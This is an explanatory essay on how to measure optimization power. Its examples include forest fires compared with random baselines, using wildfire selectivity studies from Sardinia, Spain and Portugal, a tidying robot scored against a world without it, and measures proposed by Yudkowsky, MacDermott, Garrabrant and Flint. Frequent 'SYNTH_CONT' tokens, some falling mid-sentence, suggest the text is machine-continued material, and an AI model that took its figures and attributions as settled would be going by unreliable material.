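
The first baseline amounts to tossing a coin for each tree. It typically leaves about 50 burnt trees scattered among 50 green ones. A real fire would hardly ever produce this pattern, because burning trees ignite their neighbours. The lock in the first section had the same problem when a bar joined its ten switches. Switches that must move together give only one chance to go right or wrong, and a forest that burns as a unit is similar.

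The second baseline avoids the scattered patterns, but no known mechanism makes 3 burnt trees as likely as 50 or 100. The two flat priors also differ in how much an incomplete burn lowers the score, which matters in practice because fires often leave patches unburnt. Barros, Day and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of ownership patterns on cross-boundary wildfires*, cite an analysis of 19 fires in the US Pacific Northwest in which, on average, 20 percent of the area inside a fire's perimeter had not burnt. If 20 of the 100 trees survive, the score drops from 100 bits to 30.7 under the first baseline, and from 6.7 to 2.3 under the second.

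The third baseline depends on how fire spreads. Suppose the trees stand in a row, the first one catches fire, and each burning tree ignites the next with probability *s*. All 100 burn if the fire makes 99 successful jumps, so

score = −99 log₂ *s*

If *s* is 0.999, the whole row burns about 90 percent of the time and the score is 0.14 bits. If *s* is 0.9, the score is 15 bits, and if *s* is ½, it is 99 bits, almost the same as under the flat prior over sets of trees. A score near 100 bits would therefore be reasonable if the trees were so damp or widely spaced that the fire had an even chance of making each jump, but it is far too high for a dry forest.

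This baseline, however, compares the actual result with what other fires would have done, not with what would have happened without a fire. The score of 0.15 bits means that almost any spark would have burnt the whole forest, so the dryness and the spacing of the trees explain the result better than anything peculiar to this fire.

The fourth baseline is the forest without the fire. The wiki summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* frames the question as how improbable the result would be if the process were not present. Trees do not burn without fire, so the score is infinite. That is the correct answer to that question, but a fire that burns a single tree also gets an infinite score, so the score cannot distinguish a small fire from a large one.

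The score becomes finite if one removes only this fire and lets others start. Suppose another spark has a 1 percent chance of landing in the forest each year, and each spark burns everything with probability 0.9. The chance of a complete burn within a year is 0.9 percent, and the original fire scores 6.8 bits. Over a century with the same yearly chances, the probability of a complete burn rises to about 60 percent, and the score falls to 0.75 bits. A lower score makes sense for a forest that would probably have burnt anyway, but the score now depends on the length of time considered.

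### Comparing real fires with random ones

Ecologists already compare wildfires with a random baseline, but only to test whether fires burn some kinds of land more than expected from how much of each there is. If so, they say that fires "select" or "prefer" those kinds of land.

In *Evidence of selective burning in Sardinia (Italy)*, Bajocco and Ricotta (2008) used forest service records of where 13,377 fires started between 2000 and 2004 and how much area each one burnt. They divided the burnable land into seven classes, assigned each fire to the class where it started, and ran two tests.

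1. To test the number of fires, they reassigned all 13,377 to classes at random, 1,000 times. Each class had a probability equal to its share of the land. Forests cover 16.5 percent of it, so on average they received about 2,200 fires.
2. To test the size of fires, they kept the number in each class fixed and shuffled the observed sizes among the fires, again 1,000 times.

| Land cover | Actual fires | Range in the random model | Actual mean size (hectares) | Range in the random model |
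|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban areas | 1,033 | 306–435 | 1.21 | 3.44–11.37 |
| Arable land | 4,207 | 2,870–3,160 | 7.54 | 4.40–8.56 |
| Permanent crops | 651 | 232–347 | 1.61 | 2.77–14.08 |
| Mixed farmland | 3,931 | 2,526–2,824 | 5.05 | 4.89–8.51 |
| Forests | 862 | 2,087–2,352 | 7.03 | 3.35–11.64 |
| Grassland | 746 | 837–1,002 | 14.68 | 3.29–14.63 |
| Shrubland | 1,947 | 3,728–4,066 | 9.20 | 4.41–9.84 |

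Compared with the random model, fires were more common in urban areas and on every kind of farmland, and less common in forests, grassland and shrubland. Fires that started in grassland or shrubland were significantly larger than expected by chance, while those that started in urban areas, permanent crops and mixed farmland were significantly smaller. The size of fires that started in forests and on arable land did not differ significantly from chance.

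People cause more than 90 percent of the fires in Sardinia, which explains why so many start near homes and fields. Fires grow larger in grassland and shrubland because the fuel is continuous, and stay small near settlements because the fuel is broken up and firefighters make a greater effort. A weakness of the method, which Bajocco and Ricotta acknowledge, is that it counts all of each fire under the class where it started, so a fire that begins at the edge of a village and burns into the hills counts as urban.

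We can measure how unevenly the starting points are distributed, in bits, with the divergence *D*, which we used earlier to measure the effect of natural selection. Comparing each class's share of the fires with its share of the land gives 0.23 bits per fire, or about 3,100 bits for all 13,377 fires if they are independent. This is a large departure from the baseline, but most of it seems to come from where people light fires, so it would be a mistake to credit those bits to the fires as optimizers.

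### Why the random model gives equal weight to land

The first test in Sardinia gives every hectare of burnable land the same chance of a fire. Bajocco and Ricotta justify this by arguing that fires would occur at random if all land cover types were equally prone to fire. The flat prior is therefore a hypothesis that the data can contradict. Nobody has to believe it, or to think that it describes Sardinia without some optimizing force. It has the same role as the uniform policy in MacDermott and colleagues' proposed measure of goal-directedness.

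The second test shuffles the real fire sizes, which keeps their distribution and removes only their connection with the type of land. A flat prior over sizes would have made nearly every fire look remarkably small, whatever type of land it started on. The largest fire burnt 1,815 hectares, so a flat prior up to that size would have a mean of about 900 hectares. The actual mean was 6.6 hectares, about two-thirds of the fires burnt less than one hectare, and only 172 burnt more than 100.

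*Climatic and Landscape Influences on Fire Regimes from 1984 to 2010* compares real fires in the western United States with an equal number of artificial ones. The artificial fires take their sizes, durations and dates within the year from the real records. They are circular, to remove the influence of the landscape on how a fire spreads. Their years come from a flat distribution between 1984 and 2010, to remove the effect of year-to-year differences in climate.

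Years get equal weights because the comparison is meant to detect the effect of climate, among other things. Dates within the year are not weighted equally because the artificial fires have to fall within the fire season. Otherwise, the comparison would partly have measured the difference between summer and winter. The choice of what to randomize thus depends on what the comparison is meant to measure, which is a better reason than ignorance for using a flat prior on one variable and real data on another.

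Moreno, Viedma and colleagues (2011), in *Landscape variables influencing forest fires in central Spain*, mapped 121 fires over 16 years in an area of 95 by 55 kilometres. They then placed each year's fires at random positions and angles on the map 1,000 times, keeping each fire's size and shape. The artificial fires could not overlap in the same year or spread through water or towns.

They keep fires whole partly because neighbouring points do not burn independently. Their satellite images have pixels 79 metres across, so a fire of 62 hectares covers about 100 pixels. Suppose such a fire burns only pine woodland, which covers 10.3 percent of the study area. If the pixels were independent, the probability of this would be 0.103^100, for a score of 328 bits. But if pine grows in blocks much larger than the fire, a fire placed at random has nearly a 10 percent chance of landing entirely in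 pine, and the score is a little over 3 bits. The flat prior over sets of burnt trees has the same flaw as the first calculation, because it treats each tree as burning independently.

Moreno and colleagues found that fires consistently burnt more pine woodland than their random model predicted, and less deciduous woodland and pasture. Shrubland showed no consistent pattern. Land between one and three kilometres from a road also burnt more than the model predicted. The researchers had expected the land nearest the roads to burn most, since people started most of the fires. They suggest that many fires started within a kilometre of a road and spread outwards.

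### What was available to burn

Anyone using these methods has to choose an outcome space by deciding what a fire could have burnt. This choice changes the results for Sardinia. Bajocco and Ricotta included urban areas and farmland, whereas the study of the western United States excluded them as unburnable. If we exclude them in Sardinia too, 3,555 fires remain, and grassland makes up 13 percent of the remaining land. The random model then predicts about 468 grassland fires. The actual number is 746, so grassland goes from having fewer fires than predicted to having far more. Shrubland goes from having about half the predicted number of fires to having almost exactly the predicted number.

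Barros and Pereira (2014), in *Wildfire Selectivity for Land Cover Type*, use a more local definition for fires in Portugal. They draw a ring around each fire with the same area as the fire itself, and count the fire and the ring together as the available land. If *o* is the share of the burnt land that belongs to some type, and *a* is that type's share of the available land, the selectivity index is

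(*o* − *a*) / (*o* + *a* − 2*oa*)

The index runs from −1, when the fire burns none of the available land of that type, to 1, when it burns only that type although other types are available. Suppose pine covers 60 percent of a burnt area and 20 percent of the surrounding ring. Pine then makes up 40 percent of the available land, and the index is 0.38. If the available land were the whole study area, 15 percent of which is pine, the index for the same fire would be 0.79.

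The local definition is well justified, since a fire in northern Portugal could not have burnt a field in the south. But if fires start mostly in regions full of pine, comparing each fire only with its immediate surroundings will hide that pattern, which one might want to explain. Barros and colleagues, who applied the same definition to land ownership in Oregon and Washington, state that the result depends on what one counts as available.

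Barros and Pereira mapped 5,712 fires from 1990 to 1994. The median index was −0.78 for annual crops, −0.53 for eucalyptus plantations, −0.38 for evergreen oak woodland, 0.11 for pine and 0.35 for shrubland. They then moved and rotated the 1,670 fires of 1990 at random, 500 times, partly to deal with a possible artefact of fire size. A small fire can appear highly selective wherever it burns because it often fits inside a single type of vegetation, while a large fire covers several types and so looks less selective.

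Preference for particular types of vegetation weakened as fires grew. Random placement could not account for the rate of weakening, except possibly for eucalyptus, where the result narrowly missed significance. Preference probably weakened because large fires tend to burn in severe weather, when differences in vegetation matter less. Moreno and colleagues found no such difference between small and large fires, but they had few fires above 500 hectares, so *Wildfire Selectivity for Land Cover Type* is better evidence on this point, at least for Portugal.

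Studies of northern forests also disagree. *Land cover, more than monthly fire weather, drives fire-size distribution* reports that land cover explained the sizes of fires in southern Québec better than monthly weather did. It supports the view that fires burn some fuels preferentially, but notes that an earlier study by Podur and Martell is an exception.

### Whether a fire is an optimization process

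These methods came from research on animals. Bajocco and Ricotta treat fire as a "herbivore" with different preferences for different kinds of land, and the index that Moreno and colleagues use was published in 1931 in a study of what herring eat. The analogy is useful for the statistics, but it doesn't imply that fires have goals. In Sardinia, grassland is "avoided" when one counts fires and "preferred" when one measures their size. An observer who tried to infer a single preference ordering from these results would get contradictory answers. Ignition by people and continuous fuel explain both results.

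Still, an optimization process does not need a mind. The objector thought fires qualify because their results are so consistent, and suggested they are probably something like minimizers of chemical energy. Similarly, *draft introduction to optimization* uses "optimization" "in the most general of terms" for a statistical phenomenon that, once it arises, can determine the fate of the system around it. A fire in a dry forest fits this description well.

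The proposer reasonably worries that a concept covering even fires would be too broad. If any ordering is allowed, almost every regular process counts as optimization. A rock rolling downhill would then be optimizing for low positions, and a puddle drying in the sun would be optimizing for dry ground.

Fires can still be scored when a list of outputs is required, because anyone can supply a list of possibilities. The 100-tree forest received four different scores, and the proposer then suggested a fifth way of measuring fires, by their rate of oxidation. The difficulty is that there are too many baselines and little reason to prefer one. The car factory has the same problem, yet most people would call it an optimizer, so the lack of a clear output is a poor test of whether something optimizes.

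A more useful test is Yudkowsky's condition that no description without goals works better, which kept the ice from counting as a mind. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he also proposes that describing a system by its goals and power should shorten the total message needed to describe what happens, including the part that states the goal. He expects descriptions based on optimization to work better than others when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

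A fire partly meets this last requirement. Suppose somebody removes ten scattered trees from a dense, dry stand. It becomes hard to predict the order in which the remaining trees will catch fire, but easy to predict that nearly all of them will burn. If 90 of 100 such forests burn completely, recording which ones did takes about 47 bits using the 90 percent rate, compared with 100 bits without it. The saving is the same whether one says that fires aim to burn forests or that burning trees ignite their neighbours.

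The two descriptions make different predictions when a forest has a firebreak. Suppose 100 other forests each have a wide strip of bare ground through the middle, and the fire never crosses it. If fires aim to burn whole forests and succeed 90 percent of the time, each failure has a probability of 10 percent and takes 3.3 bits to record, or 332 bits in total. The rule about neighbouring trees predicts all 100 failures, so recording them takes almost no bits. An arsonist who wanted the whole forest to burn would carry a torch across the gap, and the goal description would then predict better.

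Changing the fire's supposed goal to burning only the fuel it can reach would make the predictions right, but the goal would then just restate the mechanical rule. By Yudkowsky's standard, anyone who knows how fire spreads gains nothing by calling it an optimizer. But he acknowledges that the standard is relative to the observer. Someone who had seen many burnt forests but didn't know how flames move between trees might predict better by assuming a goal. A mind powerful enough to model human brains in detail might not need to assume goals even in people.

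## A tidying robot, and the baseline of taking the process away

Comparing a room with and without a robot can give a sensible score for the robot's optimization, although the same method gives every forest fire an infinite score. Matt MacDermott, who later led the work on measuring goal-directedness, used the robot example in 2023 in the LessWrong discussion of his post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*.

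The robot's job is to tidy a room, which can end up either tidy or untidy. MacDermott bases the default distribution on his beliefs about how the room would end up without the robot, and gives "tidy" a probability of 1 in 2,048. The robot then tidies the room and scores 11 bits. With a flat prior over the two results, it would score 1 bit.

This baseline needs no list of outputs and no equal weights, and it doesn't involve a flailing robot.

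### Running the room twice

MacDermott suggested that people who are uneasy about imaginary worlds could read the measure as a controlled experiment. They would set up a messy room, put the robot in and record the result, then set up the room the same way and repeat the test without the robot.

The experiment works because the robot is a separate object. Somebody can carry it out of the room, leave everything else where it was, and watch what happens with and without it. Other people can therefore check the 1 in 2,048 figure, just as they can check the claim that an untended saw cuts cubes whose side lengths are evenly spread.

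Checking it would take many rooms, though. One pair of runs shows only that the robot probably made a difference. If 100 rooms without a robot all stay untidy, we can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a room ending up tidy without one is below about 3 percent, so we can credit the robot with at least 5.1 bits. Crediting it with at least 11 bits in the same way would take about 6,100 rooms, all still untidy at the end. In practice, the figure would come mostly from what people already know about rooms.

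The experiment can also mislead when something else is ready to do the job. Suppose the house has two robots, and the second starts only if the first hasn't finished within an hour. If we take away the first, the second tidies the room, so the first scores zero. If we take away only the second, nothing changes because it never started, so it also scores zero. If we take away both, the room stays untidy, so the pair scores 11 bits. Each result is correct for its own comparison, but we can't work out the pair's score from the two individual scores.

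### Gone, idle or never there

In *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, Altair asks what "in the absence of" means. The question matters even for the robot, because the score depends on whether absence means that the robot is gone, is present but idle, or was never there.

| What "without the robot" means | What happens in the room | Probability of a tidy room | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
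| Somebody carries the robot out | Almost nobody tidies | 1 in 2,048 | 11 bits |
| The robot stays, switched off in the middle of the floor | The robot is now part of the mess | 0 | Infinite |
| The owner never had a robot | The owner pays a cleaner, who comes every other day | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

The first row is useful for finding out what the robot did today, and the third for deciding whether to buy one. The second row matters because an idle machine still takes up space and can get in the way.

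Calling a process idle also requires choosing a null action, which is easy for a parked car. Suppose instead that a driver keeps a car on a winding road for a minute at 100 kilometres per hour. "Doing nothing" could mean letting go of the controls or holding them in place, and either would probably take the car off the road at the first bend. It could also mean braking to a halt, which would keep the car on the road. The driver scores high against the first two baselines and almost nothing against the third.

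For a forest fire, the first two meanings make no sense. The burning wood is part of the forest, so removing the fire's matter would also remove the trees, and a fire can't be present without burning. That leaves only the third meaning, which has the infinite score.

All three are possible for a car factory. The site could be an empty field, the workers could be on strike while steel piles up at the gate, or the company could have built its factory in another town. The strike is the easiest to observe because strikes actually happen. But during a strike the country still has the factory's stock of finished cars and expects production to resume, so we can learn little from it about a country in which nobody had built the factory.

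Natural selection isn't a physical object that can be removed, but it has one of the best default distributions of any process considered here, the neutral baseline, because population genetics specifies how populations would change without selection. The method can therefore work for a process that isn't a detachable object, provided there is a theory precise enough to model everything else continuing without that process.

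Another difficulty arises if the ordering ranks states that include the process itself. Suppose the owner wants the room tidy and the robot back on its charger. Without a robot this can't happen, so the score is infinite, however little tidying there was to do. The difficulty comes from an assumption that Demski and Garrabrant (2019) identify in *Embedded Agency*. Traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, whereas a real robot is one more object in the room. The owner can avoid the problem by leaving the robot's return to its charger out of the ordering. This is harder with an animal, because its survival is usually a large part of what one would score.

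### Drawing a circle around the driver

Even when it is clear what absence would mean, somebody has to decide what to remove. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, makes this point with an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives a visitor to the airport in a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he can predict that they will reach the airport.

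To score the friend, we could rank the possible drives by how soon they reach the airport. For a baseline, we could use the visitor's uncertainty about the turns, as though the friend chose at random at every junction. Ten junctions with three options each give 59,049 routes. If only one arrives in time and the friend takes it, the friend scores 15.8 bits.

The visitor's actual beliefs differ from this baseline. He doesn't know which turns his friend will take, but he expects them to lead to the airport. If he is 99 percent sure of arriving in time, his beliefs give the friend a score of about 0.01 bits. To get the larger score, he has to forget that his friend is trying to reach the airport while still remembering the streets, the traffic and the car. Demski finds this artificial. He suspects that any algorithm for such selective forgetting would need an "agency detector", because it has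 to identify the agent before it can remove it. He concludes that the measure is better for checking agents that somebody has already located than for locating them.

This doesn't affect the 11 bits for the robot, since MacDermott knew what he was removing from the room. It is a much bigger problem for the objector, who hoped for a measure that an algorithm could apply unaided, because someone has to describe what to remove before the algorithm can start.

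Trying many circles to see which removals matter would not single out the robot, because it can't tidy without electricity. If we remove its charging socket instead, the room stays untidy with the same probability, so the socket also scores 11 bits. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) discusses a similar case from Daniel Filan. A person working to make money would stop if their liver failed, so a definition based on what happens without a part might count the liver as an optimizer for money.

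*Draft*, the 2023 post that proposes averaging over starting conditions, also contains a way to search for optimizers. Its example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The search involves changing some of the cells, running the grid again and checking whether the optimization survives. If changing certain cells destroys it, the optimizer is located "in" those cells. However, a change to empty cells might create a moving pattern that hits the optimizer and destroys it, like an asteroid. The post treats the absence of asteroids as a condition for success and doesn't count those empty cells as part of the optimizer.

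The search gives a sensible result for evolution. If somebody destroyed all life in any one square mile of the Earth's surface, the surrounding life would eventually refill it, so evolution isn't located in any particular square mile. But the search doesn't distinguish the robot from its socket, because changing either one ends the tidying.

Even when the objects are distinct, it can be unclear which one to remove. *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* raises the case of the Bible. The world would look different without it, but the credit might belong to the book or to the people who wrote it. Removing the writers also removes the book, but if only the book is removed, they could write it again. More generally, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, have recently argued that whether a system counts as an agent at all depends on a frame of reference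 that somebody has to choose.

### Whose probabilities

Other commenters under MacDermott's post were unhappy with the use of probabilities. One of them, Garrett, found it odd that learning more about how an agent works should make its results less optimized. It would be just as odd if an optimization algorithm stopped being one because its programmer knew where it would end up. The reply was that the measure concerns how surprised someone would be *if* they believed there was no optimizer, which a person can work out even while watching the optimizer. Garrett objected that nothing would then be an optimizer to somebody who knew everything.

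"Probability Infects Concepts it Touches" gives a related example. If optimizing means pushing the world into improbable states, it is unclear whether an asteroid that hits a planet is optimizing. The collision may look very improbable to most people, but astronomers can predict an asteroid's path years ahead.

MacDermott introduced the robot to answer Garrett. His 11 bits measure the difference between the actual room and the room without a robot, not doubt about what the robot will do. Knowing more can raise a score as well as lower it. If he halved his probability that the room would be tidy without the robot, from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

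This answers Garrett's objection as stated, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. Someone who knew the position of every toy and the plans of everyone in the house could predict whether the room would get tidied without the robot, apart from any true randomness in physics. The default probability would then be 0 or 1, and the robot's score would be infinite or zero. An intermediate score requires a person who doesn't know everything, or a set of rooms that differ.

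The controlled experiment takes the second option, because 1 in 2,048 can be the share of messy rooms that get tidied without a robot. But the experimenter has to choose which rooms to include. Suppose that without a robot, the room gets tidied one time in four in homes with a visiting grandparent, and one time in 2,048 in all other homes. If half the homes in the experiment have a grandparent, the robot scores 3.0 bits. If one in a hundred does, it scores 8.4. The probabilities now depend on how often each kind of home appears in the sample, rather than on anyone's beliefs.

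The commenter aysja made the most thorough version of the objection, arguing that probabilities describe a person's map of the world, whereas optimization ought to be something in the territory. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a good measure should score getting one in the desert higher. An uneven default distribution can do this by making tacos rarer there, but someone then has to know how rare they are. For aysja, working out this distribution is "the entire problem", and taking it as given means assuming most of what the measure was supposed to find.

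The claim is right that we can't learn how common tacos are by taking a logarithm, but it is too pessimistic about finding out. We could send people without any particular plan into both places and count how many come back with a taco. Default distributions can often be observed like this, and then the logarithm is a reasonable summary of them. This is hardest for things that happen only once, such as the whole history of life, because there is no second run to observe.

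aysja gives a second example that is harder to answer. An agent has two buttons. One produces the best possible world, and the other produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more, although both are equally easy to press. If the baseline is changed to random button presses, the best world scores 1 bit. But that measures the choice of button, while the larger score measures how good the result is compared with a world in which nobody had built the buttons. Most of the credit for the larger score belongs to whoever built them.

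Defenders of Yudkowsky's measure had two other replies. The first was that the score measures how much optimization happened and doesn't define optimization, just as an object's length doesn't define what an object is. This is fair, but people who assume different defaults will disagree about how much the robot optimized, whereas people using the same ruler will agree on a length even if they expected different ones.

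The second reply was to replace probability with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a thing. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, regardless of what anyone knows about it. Perhaps a system undergoes optimization when its complexity falls, though the person who proposed this was still working out the mathematics. One drawback is that complexity doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Replacing every letter of *Hamlet* with an A would greatly lower its complexity, but few people would think the result was better. Complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, as it does for any simplicity prior.

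### Measures that take the default as given

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* deals with aysja's problem by assuming a default distribution, which one can interpret as one's beliefs about the outcome if one does nothing or takes a default action. The post then considers how to turn the default, the result and the agent's preferences into a number.

One proposal takes utilities into account, so that a close second-best outcome scores higher than a distant one. Yudkowsky's measure uses the default *probability* of results at least as good as the actual one. This proposal instead uses the share of default *expected utility* that comes from those results, with utilities measured relative to the worst outcome on the list.

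Let a tidy room be worth 1 and an untidy one 0. The untidy room is the worst outcome and contributes nothing, so all the default expected utility comes from the small chance of a tidy room. The share is therefore 1, and the robot scores zero. Now add a third outcome, the house burning down, which is worth −1,000 and has probability zero with or without the robot. The share falls to about 1 in 2,046, and the robot scores 11.0 bits.

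The post rightly rejects this formula because an invented disaster can change the score. But the post is wrong that such a disaster can make the score as low as one likes. As the disaster gets worse, the differences between the other outcomes matter less, and the score rises towards Yudkowsky's.

In a follow-up three months later, MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proved that any measure satisfying six natural requirements is just expected utility with suitable units and the default set to zero, which leaves little room for a measure that adds anything new. One requirement is that the score for an uncertain result must equal the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, suggested a measure that drops this requirement.

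Garrabrant's idea is to ask how much one would have to disturb the default to do as well as the process did. The follow-up measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also served to measure natural selection. If *p* is the default distribution and *r* is any other distribution,

*D*(*p*, *r*) = Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*r*)

The score is the smallest value of *D*(*p*, *r*) among distributions *r* with at least as much expected utility as the process achieved. If the robot also repaints the walls, it disturbs the room more, but its score doesn't rise, because a smaller disturbance would have made the room just as tidy. A process that makes things worse gets a negative score, based on the least disturbance needed to return to a result as good as the default.

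With only two outcomes, the robot has nothing to waste effort on, so the score is the divergence between the default distribution and the distribution the robot achieves. The table below keeps the default probability of a tidy room at 1 in 2,048 and varies the robot's reliability. The last column swaps the two distributions in the formula to match their order in the measure used for natural selection.

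| How often the robot tidies the room | Yudkowsky's measure, on average | Garrabrant's measure | Garrabrant's measure with the distributions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 5.5 bits | 0.99 bits | 4.5 bits |
| 90 percent | 9.9 bits | 3.3 bits | 9.4 bits |
| 99 percent | 10.9 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.8 bits |
| Always | 11 bits | Infinite | 11 bits |

If the room would almost certainly stay untidy without the robot, Garrabrant's measure mostly reflects how rarely the robot fails. A robot that fails one time in ten scores about 3.3 bits, one that fails one time in a hundred scores about 6.6, and one that never fails gets an infinite score. The measure also gives finite scores to some processes that score infinitely under Yudkowsky's. For example, if nothing burns without a fire, and a fire burns the whole forest nine times out of ten, the fire scores 3.3 bits. Swapping the distributions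 makes the fire's score infinite again and the perfect robot's score finite.

Both orders still need a default. In a home where a grandparent tidies one time in four, a robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 1.7 bits by Garrabrant's measure instead of 3.3. Yudkowsky's measure changes more, with the average falling from 9.9 bits to 1.8. Garrabrant's measure is therefore less sensitive to how improbable the good result would have been without the robot, which is often the hardest number to estimate.

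### Movement towards a small target

Flint's definition doesn't use a default. In *The ground of optimization*, he calls a system optimizing if it tends to move from a broad set of starting states, the basin of attraction, towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. The system includes both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on, so for the tidy room it includes the robot, the toys and the floor.

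One of Flint's examples is a group of people building a house inside a sealed chamber, with materials, food and a blueprint. If somebody gets in at night and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. Scattering toys behind the tidying robot similarly tests whether the process recovers from a disturbance. Billiard balls fail this test, because nudging one while they are moving will probably make all of them stop in different places. A satellite also fails, because a push moves it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

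Flint's definition deals with several of the cases that cause trouble for removal. Suppose somebody knocks over a bottle of water, and without its cap the water would stay inside only one time in a thousand. Compared with that default, the cap scores 10 bits. By Flint's definition, though, the bottle, cap and water are not an optimizing system. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a drop taken out doesn't go back in. As for the liver, Flint thinks it is a mistake to look for the part that does the optimizing. He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

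In the discussion of "Meaning & Agency", Demski agreed that Flint's approach removes the need for an unnatural baseline that leaves out the agent. Somebody still has to draw a boundary by deciding which room to study, but choosing a region of the world is much easier than finding the agent inside it.

Flint does need a way to tell how broad the basin is and how small the target is. Suppose the room has eleven toys, each either in its box or on the floor. Only one of the 2,048 possible arrangements is tidy, so counting gives log₂ 2,048, or 11 bits, the same as MacDermott's figure. But if we also record which of 100 places on the floor each toy occupies, there are 101^11 arrangements and the score becomes 73 bits. MacDermott's figure would stay at 11 bits, because it depends on how often rooms get tidied without a robot, which doesn't change when we describe the floor in more detail.

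The choice of measure matters even in a simple computer program. Flint's example finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess and repeatedly adjusting it by a small step. If somebody changes the guess to 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at the right answer. Flint says the basin is every number the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. With his step size, any guess beyond about 22.4 in either direction overshoots by more each time and grows without limit.

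The numbers a computer can represent are packed much more densely near zero, so about half of them lie within the basin. But the basin covers only about 1 part in 10^307 of the length of the number line that they span. The program qualifies as an optimizing system either way, because its target is tiny compared with the basin. However, the basin's measured breadth is completely different depending on whether we give equal weight to numbers or to lengths, just as weighting a cube's side lengths equally gives different results from weighting its volumes equally.

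For other systems, the choice determines whether they count as optimizing systems at all. Flint says that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, although it tends towards maximum entropy. Nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy, so the target is almost as large as the basin. His argument measures size by counting configurations, as physicists do. The gas of 100 molecules shows how much the way of counting matters. It tends to end up with between 40 and 60 molecules in the left half of the box. This target makes up 96 percent of the possibilities if equal volumes of phase space count equally, so the gas hardly optimizes. The target makes up only 21 percent if each number of molecules from 0 to 100 counts equally, and the gas then moves from a fairly broad set to a much smaller one.

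For the gas, the laws of motion give a reason to prefer phase space. Most of Flint's examples don't need such a reason, because their targets are small by any reasonable count. Full-grown trees make up a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the surrounding atoms, whether one counts positions, shapes or chemical bonds. A rough idea of size is therefore enough for Flint's definition to sort clear cases well, but comparing how strongly a tree and a robot optimize would require an exact measure of both.

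Flint proposes to compare systems by their robustness instead, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand and how large those disturbances can be. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley recovers from a push. If a robot helps it along, the ball also gets past barriers that would have stopped it. But the robot adds weaknesses, because changing a single bit in its memory could disable it or send the ball uphill. Comparing the two systems requires deciding how to weigh the ability to get past barriers against the vulnerability to changed bits. *Draft* has the same difficulty with physical systems, since there is no obvious way to weigh a change in a particle's position against a change in its momentum.

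Equal weights can give odd results even when all the disturbances are of one kind. *Draft* suggests testing a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that keeps sending out small moving shapes. The test is to flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 generations after each flip, and count the shapes. Suppose 200 of the flips destroy the gun and the rest do no harm. On a board of 1,000 cells, the gun survives 80 percent of the flips. On a board of 100,000 cells, the same gun survives 99.8 percent, because nearly all the flips are in empty space far from it.
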